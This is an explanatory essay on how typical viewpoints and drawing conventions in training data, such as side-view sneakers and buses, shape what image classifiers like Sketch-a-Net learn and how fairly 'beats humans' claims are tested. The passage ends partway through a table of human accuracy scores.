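# How typical human drawings and viewpoints in training data limit what image classifiers recognise

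## How a classifier learns from typical pictures

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. People make these examples, and they depict most things in a few customary ways, such as a shoe from the side, a cat as a face with whiskers, or one object on an otherwise empty page. These shared customs are called drawing conventions, and photographers have similar habits of viewpoint. A classifier trained on such pictures learns these habits along with the objects. It often does well on new pictures that follow the same habits but fails on a familiar object shown from an odd angle, in another style or among extra marks.

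Suppose a small classifier is trained to recognise shoes, socks, mugs and plates from 1,000 pictures of each. Of the shoe pictures, 950 show sneakers from the side, and the other 50 are a mix of boots, sandals, clogs and high heels. These numbers are invented, but Google's game Quick, Draw! had a similar imbalance. *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017) reports that so many players drew one sneaker-like style of shoe that the game's network learned to recognise only that style.

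A class is a category on the list. A label is the class name attached to one picture, usually by a person, and the training set is all the pictures with their labels, here 4,000 of them. In the notation of Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), each example is a pair (x, y) of a picture x and its label y, and the classifier is a function that turns any x into a prediction, usually one probability per class. For a certain sneaker the output might be 0.90 for shoe, 0.07 for sock, 0.02 for mug and 0.01 for plate, and the program answers "shoe" because it has the highest probability. The probabilities must add up to one over the four classes, so the output cannot express "none of these" or "a shoe, but unlike any in the training set".

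The function has many adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the search for good ones. The program takes a small batch of training pictures, computes its probabilities for each and compares them with the labels. A formula called the loss turns each comparison into a number that is small when the correct class got a high probability and large when it got a low one. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why training works this way. The makers want a low average loss over all the pictures the classifier will ever meet, but they cannot collect all of those, so they minimise the average over the training set and hope it is a good stand-in.

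### Why a rare form counts for little

That hope depends on which pictures went into the average. A visual form is one of the distinct recurring ways in which people draw or photograph a class, such as a pizza as a slice or as a whole pie. The training distribution is how often each kind of picture occurs in the data a model learns from. If each picture counts equally, the average splits up by form:

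average error = sum over all forms of (share of the form × error on the form)

A classifier's error is the fraction of pictures it names wrongly. For two groups, *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the overall error as (1 − π)R₀ + πR₁, where π is the smaller group's share and R₀ and R₁ are the errors on the larger and smaller groups. The loss splits in the same way. In the paper's medical example, a minority makes up 10% of the patients in the training data and 30% of those in the region where the model will work, but ordinary training optimises for a minority share of 10%.

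In the shoe class, π is 0.05, so however badly the classifier does on boots and sandals, they can add at most five percentage points to its error on shoes. Their weight in the whole training set is smaller still, 50 pictures in 4,000, and with a hundred classes of 1,000 pictures each it would be one picture in 2,000. The weights also determine which improvements lower the average error most. Suppose that one setting of the parameters gains one point of accuracy on sneakers, and another gains fifteen points on all other shoes. The first lowers the average error on shoes by 0.95 points and the second by 0.75, so training that can reach only one of them favours the first. The second would need a gain of more than nineteen points on the other shoes to lower the error more. Sneakers dominate individual batches too. A random draw of 20 shoes from this training set contains on average one that is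 not a sneaker, and more than a third of such draws contain none.

Suppose the finished classifier correctly identifies 98% of new sneakers and 20% of new shoes of other kinds. Its overall accuracy on a test then depends on how many of the shoes in the test are sneakers.

| Test | Sneakers, number right | Other shoes, number right | Accuracy on shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the training set | 931 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 94.1% |
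| Both kinds equally common | 490 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 59.0% |

The upper row is a matched test, a test on pictures collected in the same way as the training data. Makers of classifiers commonly test this way, by setting aside part of their collection before training starts. The resulting score is fair for that mixture of pictures but a poor guide to performance on any other. The two rows differ only in the shares of the two kinds of shoe. The classifier is the same in both, and so is its accuracy on each kind.

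A distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a model learned from and those it is tested on. With two groups, the shift changes the overall error by the change in the smaller group's share times the gap between the two groups' error rates, here (0.50 − 0.05) × (0.80 − 0.02), or 35.1 percentage points. A large change in shares therefore does little harm if the classifier handles both groups about equally well. A shift can even raise its accuracy. For example, this classifier would score 98% on a test of only side-view sneakers.

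A kind of picture can also be missing from training but appear in use. If the training set held no sandals, the sum above would contain no term for them, and nothing in training would favour a classifier that gets them right. For this reason, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat rare and absent kinds of picture as separate problems. The two also need different remedies. One standard correction weights each training picture by the ratio of its frequency in the intended use to its frequency in training. To prepare for the equal mixture, each of the 50 other shoes would count ten times and each sneaker about half. For an absent form, the ratio would require dividing by zero, so the correction fails, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, and someone has to collect pictures of sandals.

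Modern networks have so many parameters that they typically label 95 to 100% of their own training pictures correctly, including rare ones like the 50 odd shoes, even where they do much worse on new pictures. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains this with a model in which every class is a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ by species, by perspective and by whether the bird is in foliage or in the sky. Feldman argues that a program may be unable to label members of a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one of them. When the training set contains only one, the program has to memorise its label, meaning that it gets the picture right but would probably get it wrong if the picture had not been in the training set. Memorising a clog helps with a new clog only to the extent that the two look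 alike. Nearly every new sneaker closely resembles some of the 950 in the training set, but many new clogs do not closely resemble any of the ten there. The network's failures on rare forms therefore show up on new pictures and may not appear in the training error.

### Too few examples, or a picture that fits another class better

Not every error on an unusual picture comes from a shortage of examples. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to tell the cases apart. For classes and pictures it reads:

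P(class | picture) = P(picture | class) × P(class) ÷ P(picture)

P(class | picture) is the probability that a picture belongs to a class, given what it looks like. P(picture | class) is how often members of the class look like this, and P(class) is how common the class is. P(picture) is how often such a picture turns up. It is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is most probable. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, use the same rule to describe how human vision identifies objects from images that are often ambiguous.

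Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 pictures of shoes show a tall, laceless boot in plain outline, that 1 in every 10,000 pictures of socks looks the same, and that the two classes are equally common. Then the probability that such a picture is a shoe rather than a sock is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0001), or 99%. The boot is rare among shoes, but socks look like that even more rarely. A classifier that used these frequencies would label the boot correctly. The classifier in the example has to estimate them from ten boots, and a tall shape with a foot at the bottom may well have more in common with its 1,000 socks than with its 950 low sneakers, so it answers "sock". The picture contains the information needed for the right answer, and more boots in the training set would teach the classifier to use it.

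A mug drawn from directly above without its handle is a circle. If 1% of mug drawings and 40% of plate drawings look like this, and the two kinds of drawing are equally common, the probability that the circle is a mug rather than a plate is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.40), or about 2.4%. The best possible answer is therefore "plate", which is wrong for this drawing. Kersten and colleagues make the general point that an ideal observer gets the best result on average but does not get every case right. People may misname the drawing too. The label "mug" doesn't show whether they would, because it only records what the person was told to draw.

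Collecting ten times as many drawings in the same way doesn't help the classifier recognise a mug seen from above, because 1% of the mugs and 40% of the plates would still be bare circles. Suppose the dataset's makers deliberately add overhead mugs until 40% of the mugs in the training set are bare circles too. A bare circle is now equally likely to be a mug or a plate, so the classifier can only guess. It gets some of the overhead mugs right, but mislabels some plates it used to name correctly.

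Valdenegro-Toro's notes make the same division in general terms. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from things like a small training set or gaps in it, and more information reduces it. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is in the data themselves, and more examples do not remove it. It sets the lowest error any classifier can reach on given data, which statisticians call the Bayes error. This minimum depends on the kind of picture and the list of classes, so it can change. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating how uncertain a classifier should be, notes that measuring something additional about each example can lower it. For the mug, adding a single stroke for the handle would lower it, as would using a list of classes with no plate or other round object.

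A classifier may fail on a form because it saw too few examples or because the pictures contain too little information. To find out which, researchers can add more pictures of that form, retrain the classifier and see whether the error falls, or they can show the pictures to people who don't know the labels. If people recognise a boot at once and the classifier doesn't, the picture contains enough information and the classifier hasn't learned to use it. If people also say "plate", the picture probably contains too little information. Many pictures have both problems. A sandal seen from above, reduced to a long oval with one strap, is rare in the training set and offers few clues, so extra examples would help up to a point.

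Yang and colleagues split Bayes' rule further, which reveals another way that conventions in pictures affect a classifier. They divide what is in a picture into core features, which belong to the class wherever it appears, and attributes, which may vary. A shoe's sole and the opening for the foot would be core features, and its direction of view an attribute. An attribute that appears much more often with one class than with others in training raises the probability of that class whenever it is present. If nearly all the shoes appear in profile and the socks, mugs and plates seldom do, the classifier treats the profile itself as evidence for "shoe". A shoe facing the viewer then lacks a clue that the classifier relies on, although it still has the core features of a shoe.

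### Three departures from the typical picture

An atypical input is a picture of a known class whose angle, style or added content is rare or absent in the training data. The term describes a single picture relative to a training set, whereas a distribution shift is a difference between whole collections. A matched test can contain atypical inputs, but they are as rare there as in the training set. The evidence on drawing conventions and recognition mostly concerns three departures from the typical picture, and the two causes of failure contribute differently to each.

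The first is angle, as when the same sneaker is seen from the toe, the heel or the sole. Dive into Deep Learning describes a related failure, in which a face detector did well on all its benchmarks but failed on close-ups where the face filled the picture, because its training set had none. A change of angle can also hide the parts that identify a thing, as it does with the mug, so errors on unusual views may come partly from too few similar training pictures and partly from real ambiguity in the image.

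A change of style alters how a picture renders an object without changing the object or, often, the viewpoint. The textbook's standard example of distribution shift is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. Valdenegro-Toro uses photographs and drawings of dogs in the same way. People usually recognise a cartoon dog easily, which suggests that the classifier fails because of a gap in its training set. A very sparse sketch may leave out the details that distinguish a dog from a wolf, so a failure there may have a different cause.

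Clutter means marks, objects or background in a picture that are not part of the thing to be named, such as the foot in a sneaker, the grass under it, or a sun and a name scribbled beside it. The whole shoe is present, but a classifier trained on single objects on empty pages has had no chance to learn which marks to ignore, and the extra ones may resemble another category it can choose.

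## 1981 to 2012: The views people prefer

People agree closely about which view of an object is usual. The psychologists Palmer, Rosch and Chase measured this agreement in *Canonical Perspective and the Perception of Objects* (1981), which introduced the term "canonical view". It means the view of an object that people rate best, imagine first and choose to photograph, and from which they name the object fastest. A single view need not meet all four criteria, and the experiments tested whether one does.

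### The four tasks of 1981

*What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) reports that the 1981 team took 12 photographs of each of 15 familiar objects, from the front, back, side and top and from angles halfway between these. In the rating task, people judged how good each view was. *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections* (Mezuman and Weiss, 2012) reproduces the scores for the horse, on a scale where 1 is best and 7 worst. A side view turned slightly off-axis scored best, at 1.60, with the runner-up close behind at 1.84. A view from above was clearly the worst, at 6.36.

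In the imagery task, people heard or read an object's name, pictured the object and reported how much of its front, back, side, top and bottom they could see. In the photography task, they photographed the object from the viewpoint they preferred, and independent raters judged how much of each surface the photographs showed. In all three tasks, people favoured oblique views that showed several surfaces at once.

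The naming task tested whether this preference was related to recognition. People named objects aloud from the best view, the worst view and two in between, and the less canonical the view, the more slowly they answered. *Viewpoint Effects in Naming Silhouette and Shaded Images of Familiar Objects* (Liter, Tjan and colleagues, 1997) reports that the fast views included profiles and three-quarter views (30 to 45 degrees round from the front and 12 to 15 degrees up). People answered more slowly and made more errors when they saw objects from higher up or from behind.

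These results were coarse because people chose from 12 fixed photographs, so anyone whose favourite angle fell between two of them could only pick the nearer one. The team also had no exact angles for the imagined and photographed views, only estimates of the visible surfaces. In 1995 Verfaillie and Boutsen ran a larger test with computer images of 70 objects, in which people chose the better of two views at a time. Three-quarter views again ranked highest, but people still had at most 11 views of each object to choose from.

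### Turning the object freely

Blanz and colleagues removed that limit. Their participants twisted a ball-shaped control to turn a three-dimensional computer model, and the computer recorded the exact angle at which they stopped. In the brochure task, people picked the view they would use in a brochure to give customers the best impression of the object. Thirty-six people did this with one set of models and another 28 with a second set. In the imagery task, 45 people read an object's name, pictured the object and pressed a key when the mental image was stable. A model then appeared, and they turned it until it matched what they had imagined.

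In the brochure task, the chosen angles fell into a few clusters. For the cow, the cars and the chairs, the side clusters averaged 35 to 42 degrees round from the front and 8 to 15 degrees above the horizontal. The chairs had one more cluster, straight in front. People kept both the spout and the handle of the teapot in sight. They avoided viewing the aeroplane from exactly level with it, because that view shrinks the wings to lines. Vision researchers call such a view accidental, meaning that a small turn of the object would change the picture a great deal. In 85% of the trials with chairs, people set the chair within five degrees of upright, although they could have tilted it any way they liked.

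The imagery task gave a different picture.

| | Brochure task | Imagery task |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest views | Oblique, from slightly above | Straight front or side, for most objects |
| Aeroplane | People avoided exactly level views | People preferred exactly level views |
| Shoe | Its outer side, off-axis | From straight above |
| Choices by right-handed people | 110 of the left side, 108 of the right | 184 of the left side, 42 of the right |

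This contradicts the 1981 finding that one kind of view is best in every task. The result for the shoe is the least certain, because the instructions named a "right shoe" and may have led people to think of their own foot. But an earlier study, by Perrett, Harries and Looker in 1992, supports the general pattern. They asked people to turn a wooden model of a machine part. Most chose an oblique view as the most informative, but a flat one when they matched the part to a mental image.

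Blanz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may tend to remember simple images, and a flat side view is simpler than an oblique one while still showing the characteristic outline. Or the difference may come from the tasks. Someone given the name "chair" only needs a view that distinguishes a chair from, say, a car, and a side view does that very well. A brochure picture needs more detail because it has to distinguish one chair from competing chairs.

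Either explanation suggests that drawings and photographs could have different customary views. Drawing from memory resembles the imagery task, while taking a photograph is closer to the brochure task. Liter and colleagues point out that the outline of a car or a cow is much easier to draw in profile than in three-quarter view. In their experiment, animal outlines were also easier to recognise in profile. Twelve people named 18 objects, half of them four-legged animals, shown as either grey shaded models or black silhouettes. They named the shaded animals quickly in both profile and three-quarter view, but the animal silhouettes quickly only in profile. A profile shows the rhino's horn, the camel's hump and the length of the legs relative to the body. Line drawings can have inner lines that silhouettes lack, so the comparison is only approximate. But conventions such as drawing a shoe from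 the side could plausibly have arisen because the view is easy to draw and other people recognise it.

Blanz and colleagues included invented objects, which help to separate the effect of an object's shape from that of people's experience with it. One was made of several simple solid parts and another was shaped like a "w". People didn't agree on a preferred view of these objects and tilted them in many different ways, but they agreed in avoiding accidental views and views in which one part hid another. Geometry therefore seems to rule out some views of any object, while people seem to share a favourite view only of things they already know. How people use an object seemed to matter little. If it mattered, right-handed people should have turned the teapot's handle to the right and left-handed people to the left, but in the brochure task right-handers showed only a slight tendency to do this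 and left-handers showed none.

### Two explanations of the preference

Palmer, Rosch and Chase proposed two explanations. Under the frequency hypothesis, the canonical view of an object is the one people see most often. Under the maximal information hypothesis, it is the view that gives the most information about the object's three-dimensional shape. The hypotheses predict different canonical views for many objects. For example, people mostly see dogs from above, but an oblique view from the front shows more of a dog's shape.

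Faces offer some evidence for the frequency hypothesis. Laeng and Rouw, whose results appear in *Testing the reliability of hands and ears as biometrics*, found that the best view of a familiar person's face was three-quarter, while the best view of one's own face was closer to the front, which is how people see themselves in a mirror. In 1992, Edelman and Bülthoff found evidence against the hypothesis. They showed people unfamiliar objects turning through a wide range of angles, so that every view appeared equally often, and then tested recognition on still pictures. People still recognised some views faster and more accurately than others, which exposure alone can't explain. In a 1999 textbook, Palmer gave counter-examples to both hypotheses and settled on a compromise, in which a canonical view shows what best distinguishes the object from others, as learned from the views people see most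 often. This fits most of the evidence but is too loose to predict much.

Part of the problem was a shortage of data, since laboratories had tested a few dozen objects at most. Mezuman and Weiss turned to the web for more. They reasoned that people choose good pictures of objects for web pages, so the most common view in search results should be the canonical one. They searched Google Images for twelve categories from the 1981 experiments and manually sorted the top results by viewpoint, using 400 pictures each for the car, horse, shoe and steam iron and 100 each for the other eight. In 11 of the 12 categories, the most common view was the laboratory's canonical view or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common view had come second in the laboratory with a score of 1.84.

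Sorting pictures by hand takes hours, so the researchers built a faster method for hundreds of categories. A program turned each picture into 512 numbers that describe the strength of edges in different directions and at different scales across the picture. Pictures of an object from similar angles tend to get similar numbers, so the program searched each category for the densest cluster of pictures. It then displayed that cluster side by side, and a person checked at a glance whether the pictures shared a viewpoint. For ten of the twelve original categories, the method found the same most common view as hand sorting.

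Mezuman and Weiss then applied the method to 54 everyday categories and 552 categories of mammals. The preferred view was an oblique one that shows much of the object's shape in about 20% of the categories, and a straight side or frontal view, often just the face, in more than 60%. Side and frontal views hide much of the three-dimensional shape, and some are accidental. For example, a side view of an animal may show only two of its four legs, and a slight turn reveals the others. The results didn't fit the frequency hypothesis either. The pictures commonly showed dogs from a dog's own height, although people usually look down at them. They showed vehicles from an oblique angle, although pedestrians mostly see vehicles from the side and drivers see them from behind. The most common view of a tool was different from the one its user sees while working with it.

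The case against the frequency hypothesis depends on assumptions about daily life that Mezuman and Weiss did not measure. A standing adult looks down steeply at a dog at their feet but only slightly at one across the street. Blanz and colleagues calculated that the low view of a chair their participants chose is what a standing person sees from about seven metres away. Vehicles and tools are stronger counter-examples to the hypothesis.

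The maximal information hypothesis fares worse, but the 60% figure also has limits. More than nine-tenths of the categories were mammals, and the preference for faces is strongest for animals such as cats and apes, so the figure describes photographs of animals better than photographs of furniture or tools. The verdict on the hypothesis also depends on what counts as information. Mezuman and Weiss treat side views as poor because they hide surfaces and can change abruptly. *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special* (Stewart, Fleming and Schütz, 2024) describes the flat side as the most stable view, meaning that a small turn shifts the visible points of the surface least across the image. By that measure a side view of a horse is good, but a frontal view of a cat's face still isn't, because people notice small turns away from the front most easily. In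 tests with 34 objects, people detected a slight rotation better from the front or back than from an oblique angle for 32 of them. The model predicts that advantage from the movement of surface points, but it doesn't predict which picture someone would put on a web page.

No single rule had explained people's choices of view by 2012, but Mezuman and Weiss showed that the choices are regular. They found that an object often has several preferred views, such as a side view and an oblique view that is almost as popular, and that photographs of an animal with an unusual feature tend to show that feature. The preference was weaker for broad categories such as "motor vehicle", whose members look less alike.

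### From people's choices to training data

A classifier trained on pictures from the web learns from this same selection. The preference could have been a quirk of Google's ranking, so Mezuman and Weiss repeated the analysis with Yahoo's image search and with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sources shared almost no pictures, yet the method found preferred views in all of them, usually the canonical views from the laboratory. They also ruled out plain backgrounds as the cause, because pictures with a uniform background still varied widely in viewpoint.

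ImageNet shows how this preference enters a dataset without anyone intending it. Its makers collected candidate pictures from several search engines, then had people remove those that did not contain the named object. These people had no instructions about the view. Photographers had already chosen where to stand, and someone had chosen which pictures to publish, so removing wrong pictures could not restore views that nobody had photographed or uploaded.

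The most common view of a shoe or a horse therefore has a large weight in training, as the sneakers did in the earlier example, and a view from underneath has almost none. Collecting more pictures in the same way would add some unusual views, which may help classifiers recognise those that are merely rare. Unusual views would still make up the same small share of the data.

### People are slower on odd views too

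People, like machines, recognise objects less well from unusual viewpoints. The 1981 naming task showed this, and later experiments tried to find out why.

Center, Gephart and colleagues (2022), in *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, tested viewpoints without asking people to name objects. They showed 20 students pictures of 180 household objects, for about a tenth of a second on average, and asked only whether each picture showed an intact object or a melted-looking, scrambled one. The students were right on 86% of trials with typical views and 79% with atypical ones, and answered in 573 and 599 milliseconds respectively. Rotating the picture, usually upside down, had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. An upside-down picture of a teapot shows the same parts as an upright one, so some of the difficulty with atypical views probably comes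 from the parts they hide.

Hidden parts are only part of the explanation. Liter and colleagues found that people named shaded animals more slowly from behind than in three-quarter view or profile. They then ran an ideal observer, a program that uses all the information in the pictures, to see how many stored views of each object it needed to tell the objects apart. For the shaded animals, the back views were about as distinctive as the three-quarter views, so the pictures held enough information but people were less able to use it. The shortage of examples described earlier can cause the same problem in a classifier, although this experiment could not show that people were slower because they had seen few animals from behind.

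Some evidence suggests that canonical views come from experience. In a 1995 experiment by Tarr, people practised recognising unfamiliar objects from a few arbitrarily chosen angles. They became faster and more accurate at those angles than at others, so the practised angles had in effect become new canonical views. Blanz and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people store an object as a set of views they have seen, and recognise new views by comparing them with the stored ones.

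Liter and Bülthoff (1997), in *View canonicality affects naming but not name verification of common objects*, found that people named seven common objects faster from a canonical view than from two other views. When people read the name first and only had to say whether the picture matched it, the viewpoint made no difference. Liter and Bülthoff proposed that an odd view resembles stored views of several objects, so several names compete, and that giving the name in advance removes the competition. A classifier with a fixed list of classes always has the harder task of picking one name from the whole list.

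Unusual views usually impair people's recognition only slightly. *Components of action representations evoked when identifying manipulable objects* reports that, for objects with a strong typical view, naming took an average of 1,139 milliseconds when they were upright and 1,168 when they were rotated. In the experiment by Liter and colleagues, people gave a wrong or unusable answer on only 4.3% of 1,296 trials, even though half the pictures were silhouettes and a third showed the object from behind. Those experiments mostly used views from which a person can recognise the object in about a second. Later researchers tested people and networks on the same unusual poses and limited how long people could look.

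## 2012 to 2015: The first large sketch collection and classifiers that outscored people

People who draw an object from memory also choose its viewpoint, but before 2012 researchers had few drawings by ordinary people with which to study that choice. Early work on recognising sketches used professional design drawings or artists' work, according to *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2015). *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?* (Eitz, Hays and Alexa, 2012) introduced 20,000 sketches by non-experts, 80 for each of 250 everyday classes such as teapot and car. The collection is usually called TU-Berlin, after Eitz and Alexa's university. In all, 1,350 people spent 741 hours drawing the sketches through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. TU-Berlin became the usual test for sketch recognition, and researchers still use it. For example, *SEA* (2026), a paper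 on measuring how efficiently a sketch conveys its subject, takes its 300 classes from TU-Berlin and Quick, Draw!.

### Instructions that favoured convention

Eitz and colleagues chose their classes by three criteria. The list had to cover most common objects, people had to be able to recognise each class from a sketch, and each class had to be specific enough to have relatively few visual representations. "Animal" fails the last criterion because a drawing of an animal could show a fish or a horse. Things that people draw in many different ways were therefore less likely to be included. Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues later reused these criteria for their own collection in *The Sketchy Database*. A pilot study by Eitz and Hays, *Learning to classify human object sketches*, had a similar bias. They started from the most frequent objects in a collection of labelled photographs and settled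 on 187 classes that they called "sketchable".

The workers received a class name, with no picture to copy. They were asked for an image "clearly recognizable to other humans" as a member of the class, according to Hays's lecture slides, *Sketching and More Crowdsourcing*. This gave them a reason to avoid unusual drawings. Most people will recognise an elephant drawn from the side with its trunk hanging down, but they may not recognise one drawn from behind. Hays concludes that people tend to agree on iconic representations, which are often abstract and far from the object's real geometry.

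Sangkloy and colleagues report that workers drew 68 of the 80 buses (85%) directly from the side and the other 12 at 45 degrees. They also report that nobody drew a duck in flight and that 80% of the calculators are upright and seen from the front. The photographs that Mezuman and Weiss collected from the web mostly showed vehicles at an oblique angle, so people seem to choose different viewpoints when drawing vehicles than when photographing them, as the difference between the imagery and brochure tasks suggested.

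Sangkloy and colleagues think TU-Berlin is a fairly easy test partly because people chose poses that were easy to draw. For their own collection, they showed each worker a particular photograph for two seconds, followed by a second of visual noise meant to erase the after-image. The worker then drew the object from memory in the same pose. The median drawing took 85 seconds and 14 strokes, compared with 86 seconds and 13 strokes in TU-Berlin, so the workers put in about the same effort. The researchers judged that the new drawings showed more varied poses and viewpoints, and that fewer of the rabbits had oversized teeth and ears, but they give no matching counts of side-on buses for the new collection.

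The new method didn't remove convention altogether. Sangkloy and colleagues reviewed 69,495 photographs and kept 24,819 that they thought a novice could draw. They rejected photographs in which the pose made the object ambiguous, and pictures such as close-ups of a horse's eye.

### What people and a 2012 program could recognise

Eitz and colleagues ran a second study on Mechanical Turk, in which people looked at the drawings and named the class. They were right 73% of the time, compared with the 0.4% expected from guessing at random among 250 classes. Accuracy varied widely by class. People recognised every t-shirt and 99% of the flowers, snakes and combs, but only 21% of the tyres and 11% of the pandas. They mistook 44% of the pandas for bears, 30% for teddy bears and 8% for dogs. They mistook 44% of the tyres for wheels, 16% for donuts and 6% for fans.

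Some of these answers are hardly mistakes. A tyre is part of a wheel, and a panda drawn in outline, without its black patches, looks like any other bear. The list also contains classes that overlap in meaning, such as seagull and flying bird. People named only 2.5% of the seagulls correctly, and most of the wrong answers were other kinds of bird. Mishra and Singh (2018), in *Deep Embedding using Bayesian Risk Minimization with Application to Sketch Recognition*, add table and bench, and monitor and television, to the pairs that even people find hard to tell apart.

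The researchers also built a program that named 56% of new drawings correctly. It first examined many small patches of each drawing, recorded the directions of the lines in each patch, and sorted the patches into 500 types. This reduced the drawing to a list of 500 numbers, one for the number of patches of each type. Computer scientists call this a bag of features, because the counts leave out where in the drawing each patch came from. Such features are called hand-designed because the researchers decided in advance to record line directions.

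The program then used these lists to train a support vector machine for each class, which looks for the boundary that best separates examples of that class from all the others. Each of the 250 machines scores a new drawing, and the program picks the class with the highest score. In one of Hays's examples, "bulldozer" won with a score of 0.3, against −0.2 and −0.5 for two other classes. A simpler method, which gives a drawing the most common label among the training drawings most similar to it, reached 44% accuracy.

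Hays's slides also compare people and the program class by class. The program scored between 7% and 14% on the five classes that Hays lists as difficult for it. People scored about 80% on two of these, so the drawings contained enough information that the program failed to use. People scored between 31% and 51% on the other three, so many of those drawings were hard for people too.

Schneider and Tuytelaars (2014), in *Sketch classification and classification-driven analysis using Fisher vectors*, used a more detailed way of summarising patches to reach 68.9%, close to the 73% that people scored. They also questioned the test, arguing that it should score the information a drawing conveys and not what the drawer intended. Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2015), in *Freehand Sketch Recognition Using Deep Features*, illustrate the problem with a drawing of two concentric shapes that could be a tyre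 or a donut.

Schneider and Tuytelaars used people's judgements to pick 160 classes that people could recognise without ambiguity, with an average of 56 drawings each. Programs score higher on this smaller set: Mishra and Singh's got 88.7% on it and 82.2% on the full collection, although choosing among 160 classes is also easier than choosing among 250. The smaller set is a fairer test of whether a program can recognise what people can. But it leaves out drawings that people found hard to identify, some of them probably because of an unusual view, so it may be even more conventional than the original.

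### How Sketch-a-Net works

In 2015 Yu and colleagues, at Queen Mary University of London, reported 74.9% accuracy on the full collection with Sketch-a-Net, a convolutional neural network. Such a network passes a picture through layers of filters. Each filter is a small grid of numbers that slides across the picture and gives a high output wherever the patch beneath it matches the grid's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can detect larger and more complex patterns. Training sets the numbers in the filters, so the network learns which patterns to detect instead of relying on a description designed by hand.

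Most networks of the time were built for photographs. One of the best known, AlexNet, reached only 68.6% accuracy when Yu and colleagues trained it on the sketches, slightly less than the best program with hand-designed features. They made three changes to suit drawings.

The first change was to the network's design, particularly the size of its first filters. AlexNet's first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, and newer networks for photographs had moved to 3 by 3. In a photograph, a network can recognise a small round patch as an eye or a button by its texture. A line drawing has no texture, so the same patch is just a circle, and the network needs more of the surrounding drawing to identify it. Yu and colleagues used filters of 15 by 15 pixels on a picture 225 pixels wide. They also left out a step that evens out brightness, which black lines on white don't need. Because the collection was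 small, they randomly switched off half of the units in two late layers during training to reduce memorisation of the examples. Their network had 8.5 million parameters, against AlexNet's 60 million, and scored 72.2%.

The second change gave the network the order of the strokes, which the collection stores with each drawing. People usually draw the main outline before the details, and two classes with similar parts may differ in the order people draw them. The program divides the strokes into an early, a middle and a late group. It makes six pictures, three showing one group each, two showing a pair of groups and one showing the whole drawing, and feeds all six to the network together. This raised the score by only 0.4 points, to 72.6%.

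The third change dealt with differences in detail, since one person draws a stick figure where another draws a portrait. Yu and colleagues trained five copies of the network on the same drawings at different levels of blur. They blurred a drawing by shrinking it, in the extreme case from 256 pixels across to 64, and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail and keeps the overall shape. Each network turns a drawing into 512 numbers. The program joins these into one list of 2,560 and compares it with the lists for all the training drawings, using a learned measure of similarity. It then chooses the class by a vote among the five most similar training drawings.

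| Version | Score on TU-Berlin |
|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on sketches | 68.6% |
| Sketch-a-Net, one network | 72.2% |
| One network with stroke order | 72.6% |
| Five networks with stroke order | 74.9% |
| People | 73.1% |

The last step put the program ahead of people. Averaging the five networks' probabilities, which is simpler than the voting method, gave 74.1%. The program still led, but by only one percentage point.

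Later results cast doubt on the need for a special design for sketches. Sangkloy and colleagues took AlexNet, already trained on photographs, and trained it further on 18,000 of the TU-Berlin drawings. It scored 77.29% on the remaining 2,000, and GoogLeNet, a deeper network for photographs, scored 80.85%. These scores are not strictly comparable with Sketch-a-Net's, because the networks trained on 72 drawings per class instead of about 53 and were tested on different drawings. But they suggest that training on photographs and more examples can help at least as much as filters designed for line drawings.

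### What "beats humans" meant

The title of the 2015 paper made a broad claim, which reached the public in Queen Mary University of London's *New computer program first to recognise sketches more accurately than a human*. The claim rested on a lead of 1.8 percentage points, or about 360 drawings in 20,000. Yu and colleagues divided the collection into three parts, trained the classifier on two and tested it on the third, and repeated this for each part. The training and test drawings therefore came from the same group of workers, who had followed the same instructions.

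For the buses, such a split gives about 45 side views and eight angled ones to train on, and about 23 side views and four angled ones to test on. A program that missed every angled bus could still get 85% of the class right. The test can't measure how well a program recognises buses seen from the front, because the collection has none. Sketch-a-Net's final step, which looks for the most similar training drawings, also suits this collection, because a new side-on bus has plenty of close matches. Yu and colleagues varied the training drawings by mirroring them, shifting them and turning them by up to five degrees, but none of these changes turns a side view into a different view.

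Unlike the network, the people in the comparison had not studied some 50 labelled examples of each class, drawn by other Mechanical Turk workers, before they began. This matters most where the classes overlap. Across seagull, flying bird, standing bird and pigeon, Sketch-a-Net averaged 42.5% accuracy and people 24.8%. On seagulls alone, the figures were 23.9% and 2.5%. The network could learn what workers tend to draw when given the word "seagull" and what they draw for "flying bird". A person who had never seen the collection could only go by what the words mean, and both labels may fit the same picture. The four bird classes make up 1.6% of the collection but contribute about 0.3 points of the network's 1.8-point lead, or roughly a sixth of it.

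Hays mentions one worker who named 250 sketches with 85% accuracy, a higher score than any of the networks described so far. That worker may have been unusually careful, or may have learned the list of classes by using it, and one person's results on 250 drawings can't show how well a practised group would do. They do show that 73% was an average for paid volunteers, not an upper limit on human ability.

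The human score also depends on what counts as a right answer. In *Game of Sketches*, Sarvadevabhatla, Surya and colleagues (2018) tested this with a guessing game based on the 160 less ambiguous classes. They showed 1,108 people the drawings one stroke at a time and let them type any word at any point. The researchers took the last guess as the person's answer to the complete drawing and scored it under increasingly generous rules.

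| What counted as correct | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the exact class name | 67.3% |
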